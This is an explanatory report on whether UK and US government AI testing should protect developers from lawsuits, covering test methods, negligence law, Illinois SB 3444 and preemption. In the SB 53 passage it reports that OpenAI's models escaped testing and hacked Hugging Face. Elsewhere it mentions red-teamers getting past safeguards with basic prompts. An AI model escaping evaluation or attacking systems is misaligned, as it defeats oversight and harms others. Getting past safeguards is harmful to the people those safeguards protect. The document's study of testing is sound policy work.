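# Should government AI safety tests protect developers from lawsuits?

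## What do government AI testers do, and what is liability protection?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are small government bodies that test advanced AI models, often before the public can use them. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic give these bodies access to new models by agreement. The testers check for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and tell the developer what they find.

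Some companies and legislators want developers that take part in this testing to gain some protection from later lawsuits over harm that their models helped to cause. Judging that idea requires some knowledge of what happens in a test and how a claim for damages succeeds or fails.

### Two testers and their legal standing

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as part of its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute is not a regulator and provides "a secondary check". In *Our First Year* (November 2024), its director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, described a government plan to put it on a statutory footing, which it then lacked. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

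The American body has had three names in about three years. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name does not limit the centre to machines cleverer than people. This report uses CAISI, the name under which the centre signed its 2026 agreements, for all periods from here on.

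CAISI has a weak legal basis. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes it as a research unit that reports to NIST's director and takes its tasks from the Commerce Secretary and the president's AI Action Plan. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish such a centre by statute. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that this would help to insulate it from political pressure, which has been considerable. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If Congress or a state gave legal effect to a CAISI test, it would be relying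 on a body that the executive branch can rename, redirect or perhaps close without a vote in Congress.

### The agreements that give access

The US institute signed the first American agreements, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It was to receive the companies' major new models before and after public release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

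On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other parts of government take part. Developers participate voluntarily, and the agreements' stated aims include "voluntary product improvements".

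AISI's access has a similar basis. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had worked with it by the end of its first year, and Microsoft announced a collaboration with it in May 2026, on the same day as the American agreements.

### One test from start to finish

In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. AISI announced the test on its blog on 19 November 2024. The test is a useful example because both governments took part and both the access agreement and the outcome became public. The details about methods below come from the institutes' general accounts of their work and from other tests.

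The August memorandum had given the US institute access to Anthropic's models, and the two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models together. AISI cannot test everything that companies release, so it picks models by a rough estimate of danger, based on the computing power used in training and how widely people will be able to use the model. Testers may receive a different version from the one customers will get. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with weakened or removed safeguards, because testers can learn little from a model's refusals about what it could do if someone got past them.

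Government testers examine a short list of hazards. In early 2024 AISI named misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, systems that act with little supervision, and the strength of safeguards. It chose these areas because it thought the risks were significant and plausible, and because it had or could borrow the expertise. CAISI's remit is narrower. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs CAISI's evaluations of national security risks towards "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

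The test tasks come in several kinds, and a single exercise may combine them:

- Automated question sets give a quick reading. AISI put 101 microbiology questions to models released between 2021 and 2023 and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60%. A newer set is DualChem, 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI, on a subject that the government chose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly. Models also went on to answer most questions that they had themselves recognised as potentially dangerous.
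- In red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to draw harmful help out of it. Before the 2023 summit, AISI and the company Faculty AI got past the safeguards of models then on the market at once with basic prompts. More elaborate methods took a couple of hours.
- Agent tests give the model tools and a goal. In spring 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyber-attacks from beginning to end.
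- Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who do not, much as a drug trial compares treatment with placebo. They come closest to measuring danger in the world, and the method is still unsettled: CAISI put draft guidance on it out for public comment only on 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

All of these depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing time and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full abilities. A model may score low because it lacks an ability or because the testers did too little to bring it out.

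The testers then report to the developer. AISI does not warrant that its feedback is accurate. The developer can fix all or some of the problems the testers found, or disagree and do nothing.

The institutes publish only some of their work. They announced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test and, a month later, a joint test of OpenAI's o1. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, and holds back results that are commercially or nationally sensitive. In the United States, less has come out since mid-2026. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and asked the officials to let it publish where possible (Budd, 2026). By November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped. CAISI has since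 released its draft guidance on uplift, however, and in July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But an American court that wanted to know what CAISI had found in an American company's model might well have no public report to read.

The developer decides whether and when to release a model. Anthropic, for example, decided when to release Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI disclaims responsibility for release decisions and does not certify any model as safe, and CAISI's agreements likewise provide advice and information. Newer federal initiatives are also voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring cyber capability. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House finalised voluntary cyber tests in August without at first giving details.

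### A tested model and a lawsuit

Suppose a developer, Selwood, gives CAISI its newest model six weeks before launch. The testers find that the model can carry out most stages of an attack on a simulated company network, and that one style of prompt gets past the safeguards against such use. They tell Selwood, which blocks that style of prompt and releases the model on schedule. Five months later, a criminal with modest skills finds a different way past the safeguards and uses the model to help shut down a hospital group's computers for nine days. Two patients die who would probably have lived otherwise. The losses come to $400 million, the police never find the criminal, and the hospitals and the patients' families sue Selwood.

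Their claims fall under tort law, which lets people recover money for harm that others wrongfully cause. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law. The most general tort is negligence, and the families would have to prove four things: that Selwood owed them a duty to take care, that it fell short of the standard of care, that this caused the deaths, and that they suffered a loss the law recognises. Each is open to dispute here. Selwood would argue that it owes no duty to strangers whom a criminal attacks, and that the criminal, not the company, caused the harm. US courts often reject the second argument if the crime was foreseeable. The hospitals face an extra obstacle because many courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss.

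The fight would probably centre on the standard of care: what would a reasonable developer have done? As AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains, courts weigh the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the harm and the burden of precautions. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand reduced this to algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

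B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, L the size of the loss, and P the probability of the loss if nobody takes the precaution. (If the precaution only lowers the risk, P is the amount by which it lowers it.) Say that two more months of work on safeguards would have cost Selwood $3 million and cut the chance of a $400 million loss by two percentage points. The work was worth $8 million in avoided harm, so skipping it was negligent.

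In a real trial nobody knows P, so lawyers argue from substitutes, such as what other companies do, what regulators require and what the defendant had been told. A government test is an attractive substitute because it looks like an outside measurement of the risk. How well it measures the risk depends on what the testers looked for and how hard they looked.

The other main route is product liability, which applies to sellers of defective products. US law recognises three kinds of defect: a manufacturing fault in a particular item, a dangerous design, and an inadequate warning. The families would allege a dangerous design, and in many states would have to show that a safer one was feasible. Some of this law imposes strict liability, under which a seller must pay for harm caused by a defect however careful the seller was. Evidence that Selwood behaved responsibly by going to CAISI would then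 be largely irrelevant, although the test results might still help to show whether the design was defective.

Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead. Garcia sued for negligence and product liability after her 14-year-old son's suicide.

### Forms of protection, from strongest to weakest

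A liability shield is any rule that blocks or limits a claim because the defendant met some condition. Lawyers call it a safe harbour if the condition is a specified course of conduct, such as sending the model for testing and fixing what the testers find. Either term can refer to weak or strong protection, so people who agree on "a safe harbour for tested models" may have very different rules in mind.

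Immunity is the most complete protection. If a legislature bars lawsuits over a certain class of harm, the judge dismisses the case against Selwood at the start, however careless the company was. Congress gave makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products something close to this in the PREP Act of 2005, with an exception for wilful misconduct. Parties to a US lawsuit can normally demand each other's internal documents, but if the case ends before that stage, the families may never learn what CAISI told Selwood. Harm from an AI system can be hard for people to prove, or even to notice, according to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by a Commerce Department agency. Access to internal documents therefore matters more for AI than for most products.

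Preemption can have nearly the same effect as immunity. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which can include state claims for damages. If Congress barred states from adding safety requirements for models that CAISI had tested, Selwood would argue that a jury verdict against it for inadequate safeguards imposed such a requirement. If the judge agreed, the claim would fail. A claim that Selwood had lied to its customers might survive, depending on how Congress worded the bar. A state legislature cannot preempt its own law, but it can grant immunity from it.

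With a conclusive defence, Selwood still has to answer the suit but wins once it proves that it met the condition. This is the strong version of what lawyers call a regulatory compliance defence. The parties would argue about whether Selwood met the condition, including whether CAISI tested the version that Selwood released or an earlier one, and whether blocking one style of prompt fixed the weakness or only the example that the testers found. If Selwood wins on those points, evidence that a reasonable developer would have done more makes no difference.

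A damages cap limits how much a developer has to pay without changing whether it is at fault. With a cap of $50 million, the hospitals and families could prove their entire case and still recover only $50 million of their $400 million loss, leaving them and their insurers to bear the rest. The Price-Anderson Act has capped liability for US nuclear accidents since 1957, but it also requires plant operators to fund a large pool of compensation. A cap alone would not create such a pool for people harmed by AI.

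A rebuttable presumption requires the court to assume that Selwood took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise. The families already have to prove negligence, on the usual civil standard of more likely than not, so a presumption that ordinary contrary evidence can rebut changes little. It matters more if the statute demands stronger proof than usual, or if it also covers product liability and presumes that the design was sound. Presumptions can also favour claimants. A Rhode Island bill, S0358, would have presumed that an AI system had whatever mental state a claim required, because claimants could seldom prove one.

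The weakest protection needs no new law. Selwood can offer its dealings with CAISI as evidence of care, and the jury can give them whatever weight it likes. But the families can use the same dealings to show that Selwood knew before launch that its model could carry out most of a network attack and that there was at least one way past the safeguards. That would make it much harder for Selwood to argue that the crime was unforeseeable.

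The ranking is rough, because a $5 million cap could be worth more to Selwood than a conclusive defence to only one of the families' claims.

### Floor or ceiling

The strong forms differ from the weak ones in whether the test sets a floor or a ceiling on the care the law requires. If the test is a floor, refusing it or ignoring its results counts against a developer, but taking it does not settle the question of fault. The families can still argue that Selwood should have looked for other ways past its safeguards. If the test is a ceiling, the law requires no more than the test did, and the families cannot make that argument. Immunity, preemption and a conclusive defence all make the test a ceiling for the claims they cover. A presumption, or a rule that treats the test only as evidence of care, can leave it as a floor. A cap sets neither, because it limits what Selwood pays without changing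 what Selwood should have done.

In 2024, NTIA treated safe harbours for AI developers as an open question and recorded a warning from The Future Society, a think tank, about "liability-washing", in which companies seek outside audits to escape liability. The same worry applies to government tests, as does the case for rewarding developers that submit to them. Whether AISI's and CAISI's tests could support a ceiling, or only a floor, depends largely on how much a court could learn from a good result about the harm at issue.

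## Who has proposed that government testing should protect developers from lawsuits?

OpenAI made the clearest proposal, in March 2025, and a bill in the Illinois Senate came closest to turning the idea into law. The bill stalled in May 2026, and OpenAI has since publicly opposed the broadest forms of protection. Several proposals that people cite in this debate offer relief from state AI regulation rather than from lawsuits by people whom a model has harmed.

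### OpenAI's first proposals

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply, signed by its vice-president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government (Lehane, 2025). The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, perhaps through a reworked version of the body that became CAISI. Companies could have their models tested on the secure premises of federal agencies. In return they would get easier routes to government contracts, classified intelligence about threats, and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security".

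OpenAI's submission is unclear about how much protection the company wanted. The word "including" implies protections besides preemption, but the submission names none. Its only example of state legislation to preempt is California's SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it in September 2024. Lehane also complained of uncertainty from "some state-based liability regimes", which could mean statutes like SB 1047 or ordinary negligence law. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

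The submission proposes protection for "participating companies" and does not require them to pass a test or fix what the testers find. In an interview with Bloomberg, carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said that part of the incentive to work with the federal testers should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

Five months later OpenAI took a similar idea to California, where legislators were debating SB 53, a bill on safety disclosures by frontier developers. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". He argued that federal evaluators could use sensitive information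 and national security expertise to run tests that a state "simply cannot do".

This letter concerns regulation and mentions liability only once, in a passage about small developers that a "liability regime" might push out of the state. If California had agreed, a developer with a CAISI agreement could have skipped the state's safety rules, but anyone injured by its model could still have sued. California enacted SB 53 that September. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

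### Illinois SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois Senate on 4 February 2026, and by April OpenAI was backing it. The bill used the same two alternatives as Lehane's letter to Newsom, a European commitment or a federal agreement, but offered developers a much larger benefit. Under section 10(a), a developer that met the conditions would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly.

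A critical harm is death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through the model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

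The bill would not have helped Selwood, the imaginary developer whose model a criminal used to shut down a hospital group's computers. That attack caused two deaths and $400 million of losses, which fall short of both thresholds. Even a far bigger attack might not have qualified, because a human was directing the model. Cyber-attacks are one of the main things that government testers look for, but the bill would have shielded developers only from claims over attacks that a model carried out more or less by itself.

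Suppose instead that a small group uses Selwood's model to make a nerve agent and seriously injures 150 people. The shield would then apply, and the victims would have to prove intent or recklessness. Showing that a reasonable developer would have spent another $3 million on safeguards would no longer be enough, because that would prove only negligence. The bill defines neither intent nor recklessness, but recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. The shield would also block strict product liability claims, because the bill's wording covers liability of every kind.

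The size threshold also has the odd result that victims can lose their negligence claims because more people were hurt. If the nerve agent had seriously injured 99 people and done little damage to property, all of them could have sued for negligence, but if it had seriously injured 100, none of them could have.

To earn this protection by the ordinary route, a developer had to do three things:

- publish a safety and security protocol, meaning a summary of how it tests for critical harms, what risk thresholds it uses and how it guards against them;
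- follow that protocol before releasing the model;
- publish a report with the model that summarised the test results and the steps it had taken.

The developer chose its own thresholds and could redact trade secrets. It could also skip these steps for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated.

Section 10(b) offered a shortcut that involved government testing. A developer that had "produced" a protocol substantially like the one in the bill would count as having complied with section 10(a) if it also signed an agreement with a federal agency. Under section 10(b)(2), the agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation, facilitate evaluations of cyber, biological and other risks, and allow the government to release information about evaluations of models already on the market.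 The developer then had to certify to the state's attorney general that the agreement met those terms. A false certification would violate the act, although the bill set no penalty.

Section 10(b)(2) did not require a good result, or even a test of the model that went on to cause the harm. The signed agreement would have satisfied the clause even if CAISI had told Selwood that its model gave serious help with nerve agents, or had been too busy to look at the model at all. The government had to be free to publish information about its evaluations, but it did not have to publish any.

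A bad result would have mattered only indirectly. If CAISI had warned Selwood and Selwood had released the model unchanged, the victims could have used the warning as evidence of recklessness. A developer would therefore have been legally safer if CAISI had never examined its model than if it had received an alarming report and done too little about it. A defendant facing a billion-dollar claim would also have argued that the shortcut removed the recklessness exception, because a developer that used the shortcut was deemed to have complied with all of subsection (a), which contains the exception. A court would probably have rejected that argument, since the bill's official synopsis separates the exception from the publication requirements.

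### Which models would have qualified

The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computational operations or if it had "a compute cost that exceeds $100,000,000". On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models his company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). When Cunningham filed the bill, many people had assumed that any leading model would exceed that threshold. The operation count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold, since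 Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models.

The $100 million test might rescue some of the others, but probably not many. As a rough illustration, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training with 10^26 operations would then take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

at a cost of about $139 million. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would cost about $97 million and miss both thresholds. If computing were much cheaper than this, the dollar test would bring in no model that the operations test had missed.

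A developer could argue for a broader reading because the bill does not explicitly limit "compute cost" to the final training run. If failed experiments or the cost of serving customers counted, the threshold would be easy to reach. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The share spent on any one model is not public.

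SB 3444 would have denied legal protection to models below its computing threshold, whereas most AI laws exempt such models from a duty. If two developers had released equally dangerous models, the one that trained its model more efficiently might have remained open to ordinary lawsuits while the other was protected. Anthropic no longer considers 10^26 FLOPs an adequate threshold for regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold alone would miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

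### The argument over the bill

OpenAI and others who favour protection have given three main reasons over the past two years. One is Lehane's argument that because testing is voluntary, the government should offer developers an incentive to take part. Testing does carry a legal risk for developers, because it can produce evidence that a future claimant could use against them. However, all five companies that have signed agreements with CAISI did so without any liability protection, so they evidently didn't need it to sign. It might still be necessary to get fuller access, or to keep companies taking part after an embarrassing result.

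Supporters also want a single national rule. Lehane's 2025 submission counted 781 AI-related state bills that year and warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies. Even if that argument justifies a federal law, it does little to justify SB 3444, because Illinois could change only its own law and people injured elsewhere might have sued under another state's law. The bill does seem to have been written with a national rule in mind, since it would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

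The remaining reason is predictability, since a developer should be able to find out in advance what the law requires of it. SB 3444 would have helped by replacing an open-ended question about reasonable care with a list of documents. But it would also have given the parties new phrases to dispute, such as "materially enabled" and "no meaningful human intervention", and an enormous sum could depend on each of them.

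Critics focused on how little the bill required. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called its approach "pretty indefensible" in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. He argued that developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events by meeting a very weak requirement. Weil is not a neutral observer, since he has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, but the bill's text supports his criticism. A developer using the federal route might not even have had to publish its safety plan, because section 10(b) requires only that it has "produced" one.

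Anat Lior of Drexel University made a different objection to Munis. She said companies that engage in highly dangerous activities typically have to pay for the harm they cause whatever their state of mind, so a test of intent or recklessness sets a very low bar for developers. US courts impose this strict liability on work such as blasting, but they have not decided that it applies to training or releasing a frontier model. Even the ordinary negligence standard, though, is much tougher than the one in the bill.

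Anthropic also opposed SB 3444. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is an overstatement, since the bill would not have shielded developers from liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct. Anthropic was supporting a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable for certain harms to children. The public seems to have been hostile to an exemption too. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report in which Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described it, the question did not mention any conditions that the companies would have to meet, and fewer people might have opposed the exemption if it had.

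The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records a series of extended committee deadlines for the bill and no vote. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee, which decides where bills go next and where many bills stall. In July Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires outside audits and, according to the Legal Examiner, leaves ordinary negligence and product claims in place. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315.

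### OpenAI after the Illinois bill

Eleven days after SB 3444 went back to the Assignments Committee, OpenAI proposed a federal plan that treats liability very differently from the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy as thezvi, wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the plan ruled out blanket safe harbours and that CAISI would recommend safety measures but could not block a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) confirms both points, with some qualifications.

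Under the plan, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend mitigations. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could go ahead "without penalty". The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, observed that the requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models.

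The blueprint says that the law should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and avoid "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had been supporting SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for those same harms. The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower protection, such as a presumption of reasonable care for developers that follow CAISI's recommendations, but OpenAI did not propose one. As the Institute for Security and Technology noted, the blueprint offers a single principle on liability and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard.

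A later article, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, contains a hint of the older view. In it, Lehane (2026) argued that CAISI could shift the emphasis towards preventing harm, "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". He did not ask for a shield from lawsuits, but people who want one could use the same reasoning, because if testing prevents harm, there is less need for lawsuits to deter it.

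### Two meanings of preemption

The blueprint also proposes that Congress preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". Whether this would affect lawsuits depends on a distinction that people often miss in the political debate.

State AI regulation, such as California's SB 53, requires developers to publish or report certain information, and public officials enforce it. Injured people bring claims for damages themselves, usually under much older and more general law that judges mostly developed case by case. Congress can override the regulation without barring those claims. Selwood would then no longer have to file safety reports in California, but the hospitals and families could still argue that Selwood had been negligent.

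The Supreme Court drew this line in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). After a woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her, her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a guard. A federal statute barred states from setting their own boat safety standards by "law or regulation", but the Court unanimously let the claim proceed. It read those words to mean rules made by legislatures and agencies. It also pointed to the statute's savings clause, which expressly preserved liability under common law, the law that judges make.

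The result can be the opposite if Congress bars additional state "requirements", because the Court has sometimes read that word to cover damages claims. Until there is legislative text, a promise to preempt "state AI laws" is therefore little guide to whether an injured person could still sue.

Of OpenAI's two federal proposals, the March 2025 submission put preemption under the heading "liability protections" and complained about liability regimes, so a reader could fairly take it as a request for relief from both regulation and damages claims. The blueprint refers to laws that "seek to regulate" frontier risks, which describes statutes like SB 53 much better than the general law of negligence. A state statute that makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic AI harm is harder to classify. It creates a claim for damages but also targets the same risks as the federal rules, so a developer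 would have a respectable argument that Congress had displaced it.

### What Congress has considered

The most detailed federal text is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not those on use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling" on what state legislators could enact.

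Under that wording, most negligence claims would probably survive, because negligence law applies to everyone and does not specifically regulate AI development. But the parties would still dispute which claims amount to regulating development. If the families argued that Selwood should have trained its model differently, Selwood would reply that they were trying to regulate development through a jury. A claim that Selwood should have held the model back or monitored its users would be more likely to survive, since those are matters of deployment.

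Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed going further, according to a Reuters report summarised in September 2026 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their bill would give developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block some releases, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, so outsiders could not tell whether "state AI laws" would include claims for damages, or whether an injured person could sue for breach of the new duty.

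A legislator can support preempting some state regulation without supporting protection for developers from lawsuits. Four months after Trahan and Obernolte proposed suspending some state regulation, Trahan put forward the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

None of these proposals, as published or reported, would protect a developer from damages in return for taking a government test. The nearest federal bill is probably the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided the developers publish technical information about the models. A developer could meet that condition without dealing with CAISI. Congress has also been slow to act on AI. Eleven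 AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

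## When does government approval protect makers of drugs, devices and pesticides in US courts?

Nobody may sell a new prescription drug, artificial heart valve or weedkiller in the United States without a federal agency's permission. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs and medical devices, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews pesticides. Both can keep a product off the market, a power that CAISI lacks over AI models. Yet courts have usually required more than agency approval to end an injured person's lawsuit against the maker. The makers that won could generally point to a statute in which Congress had displaced state law, or to a federal rule that stopped them from doing what the injured person said they should have done.

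### Express and implied preemption

Preemption is express if Congress has written a clause specifying which state laws the federal statute overrides. The parties then argue mostly about the clause's wording. Preemption is implied if no clause covers the claim but state and federal law still conflict.

Courts recognise two main kinds of conflict between federal and state law. One is impossibility, where a company cannot obey both laws at once. The other is where the company could obey both, but the state's rule would be an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.

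Obstacle arguments are harder to judge. Michael Herz, a law professor at Cardozo, gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). If federal law requires a 50% cut in emissions and New York requires 75%, a factory can satisfy both by cutting 75%. But federal officials may have chosen 50% because they thought a bigger cut would cost too much. The dispute is then over whether states may require more than the federal figure.

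### Brand-name drugs

Congress has never written a preemption clause for prescription drugs, so their makers must rely on implied preemption. The drug company Wyeth made this argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it.

Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant gave her Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by "IV push", an injection into a vein. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated Levine's hand and then her forearm. Using a drip instead would have removed almost all of the risk. Phenergan's label warned against letting the drug into an artery but did not specifically warn about IV push. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to account for her earlier settlement with the clinic.

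The FDA approved Phenergan in 1955 and later approved changes to its label. Wyeth argued that it could not lawfully have used a stronger warning than the approved one. The Court disagreed, by six votes to three. An FDA regulation lets the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning first and get approval afterwards. Wyeth had good reason to do so, because at least 20 earlier Phenergan injections had led to gangrene and amputation. The FDA could have rejected the new warning later, but Wyeth needed "clear evidence" that it would have, and had none. The trial judge had found no sign that either Wyeth or the FDA had given more than passing attention to the choice between IV push and a drip.

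Wyeth also argued that juries would frustrate Congress's purpose if they could second-guess an expert agency. It relied on the preamble to a 2006 regulation, in which the FDA declared that its labelling decisions set both minimum and maximum standards. The Court gave the preamble no weight because the FDA had reversed its long-held view without giving a reasoned explanation or inviting comments on the change. The Court also thought lawsuits helped the FDA, which had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, because they could expose previously unknown dangers.

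The Court contrasted Wyeth's case with *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the claimant said Honda should have fitted airbags. The Department of Transportation had considered and rejected requiring airbags in all cars, and had instead adopted a formal rule that phased in a mix of safety devices. A verdict that every car needed an airbag would have conflicted with that rule, so federal law displaced the claim. The FDA had made no comparable decision about IV push.

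A brand-name maker can win if the FDA has refused the warning. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), more than 500 people who took Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax sued because their thigh bones broke in an unusual way. Merck had asked the FDA in 2008 to let it add a warning about "stress fractures", and the FDA had refused. Merck said this proved the agency would have rejected any warning about the problem. The patients replied that the FDA had objected only to Merck's misleading description of the fractures. The label gained a warning about the fractures in 2011.

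The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts with a stricter definition of "clear evidence". A maker must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the maker it would not approve the warning. The refusal must be an official act with the force of law, so a reassuring conversation with an official or silence from the agency is not enough. Judges, not juries, decide whether the maker has met this test.

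### Generic drugs

Someone who takes a generic version of the same drug can be much worse off. Since 1984, companies have been able to get a generic approved by showing that it is equivalent to an approved brand-name drug, without repeating the clinical trials. In return, the generic's label has to match the brand-name label.

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy each took generic metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe, often irreversible neurological disorder. According to studies cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing* (2011), up to 29% of people who take the drug for that long develop the disorder. The women said the makers should have given a stronger warning.

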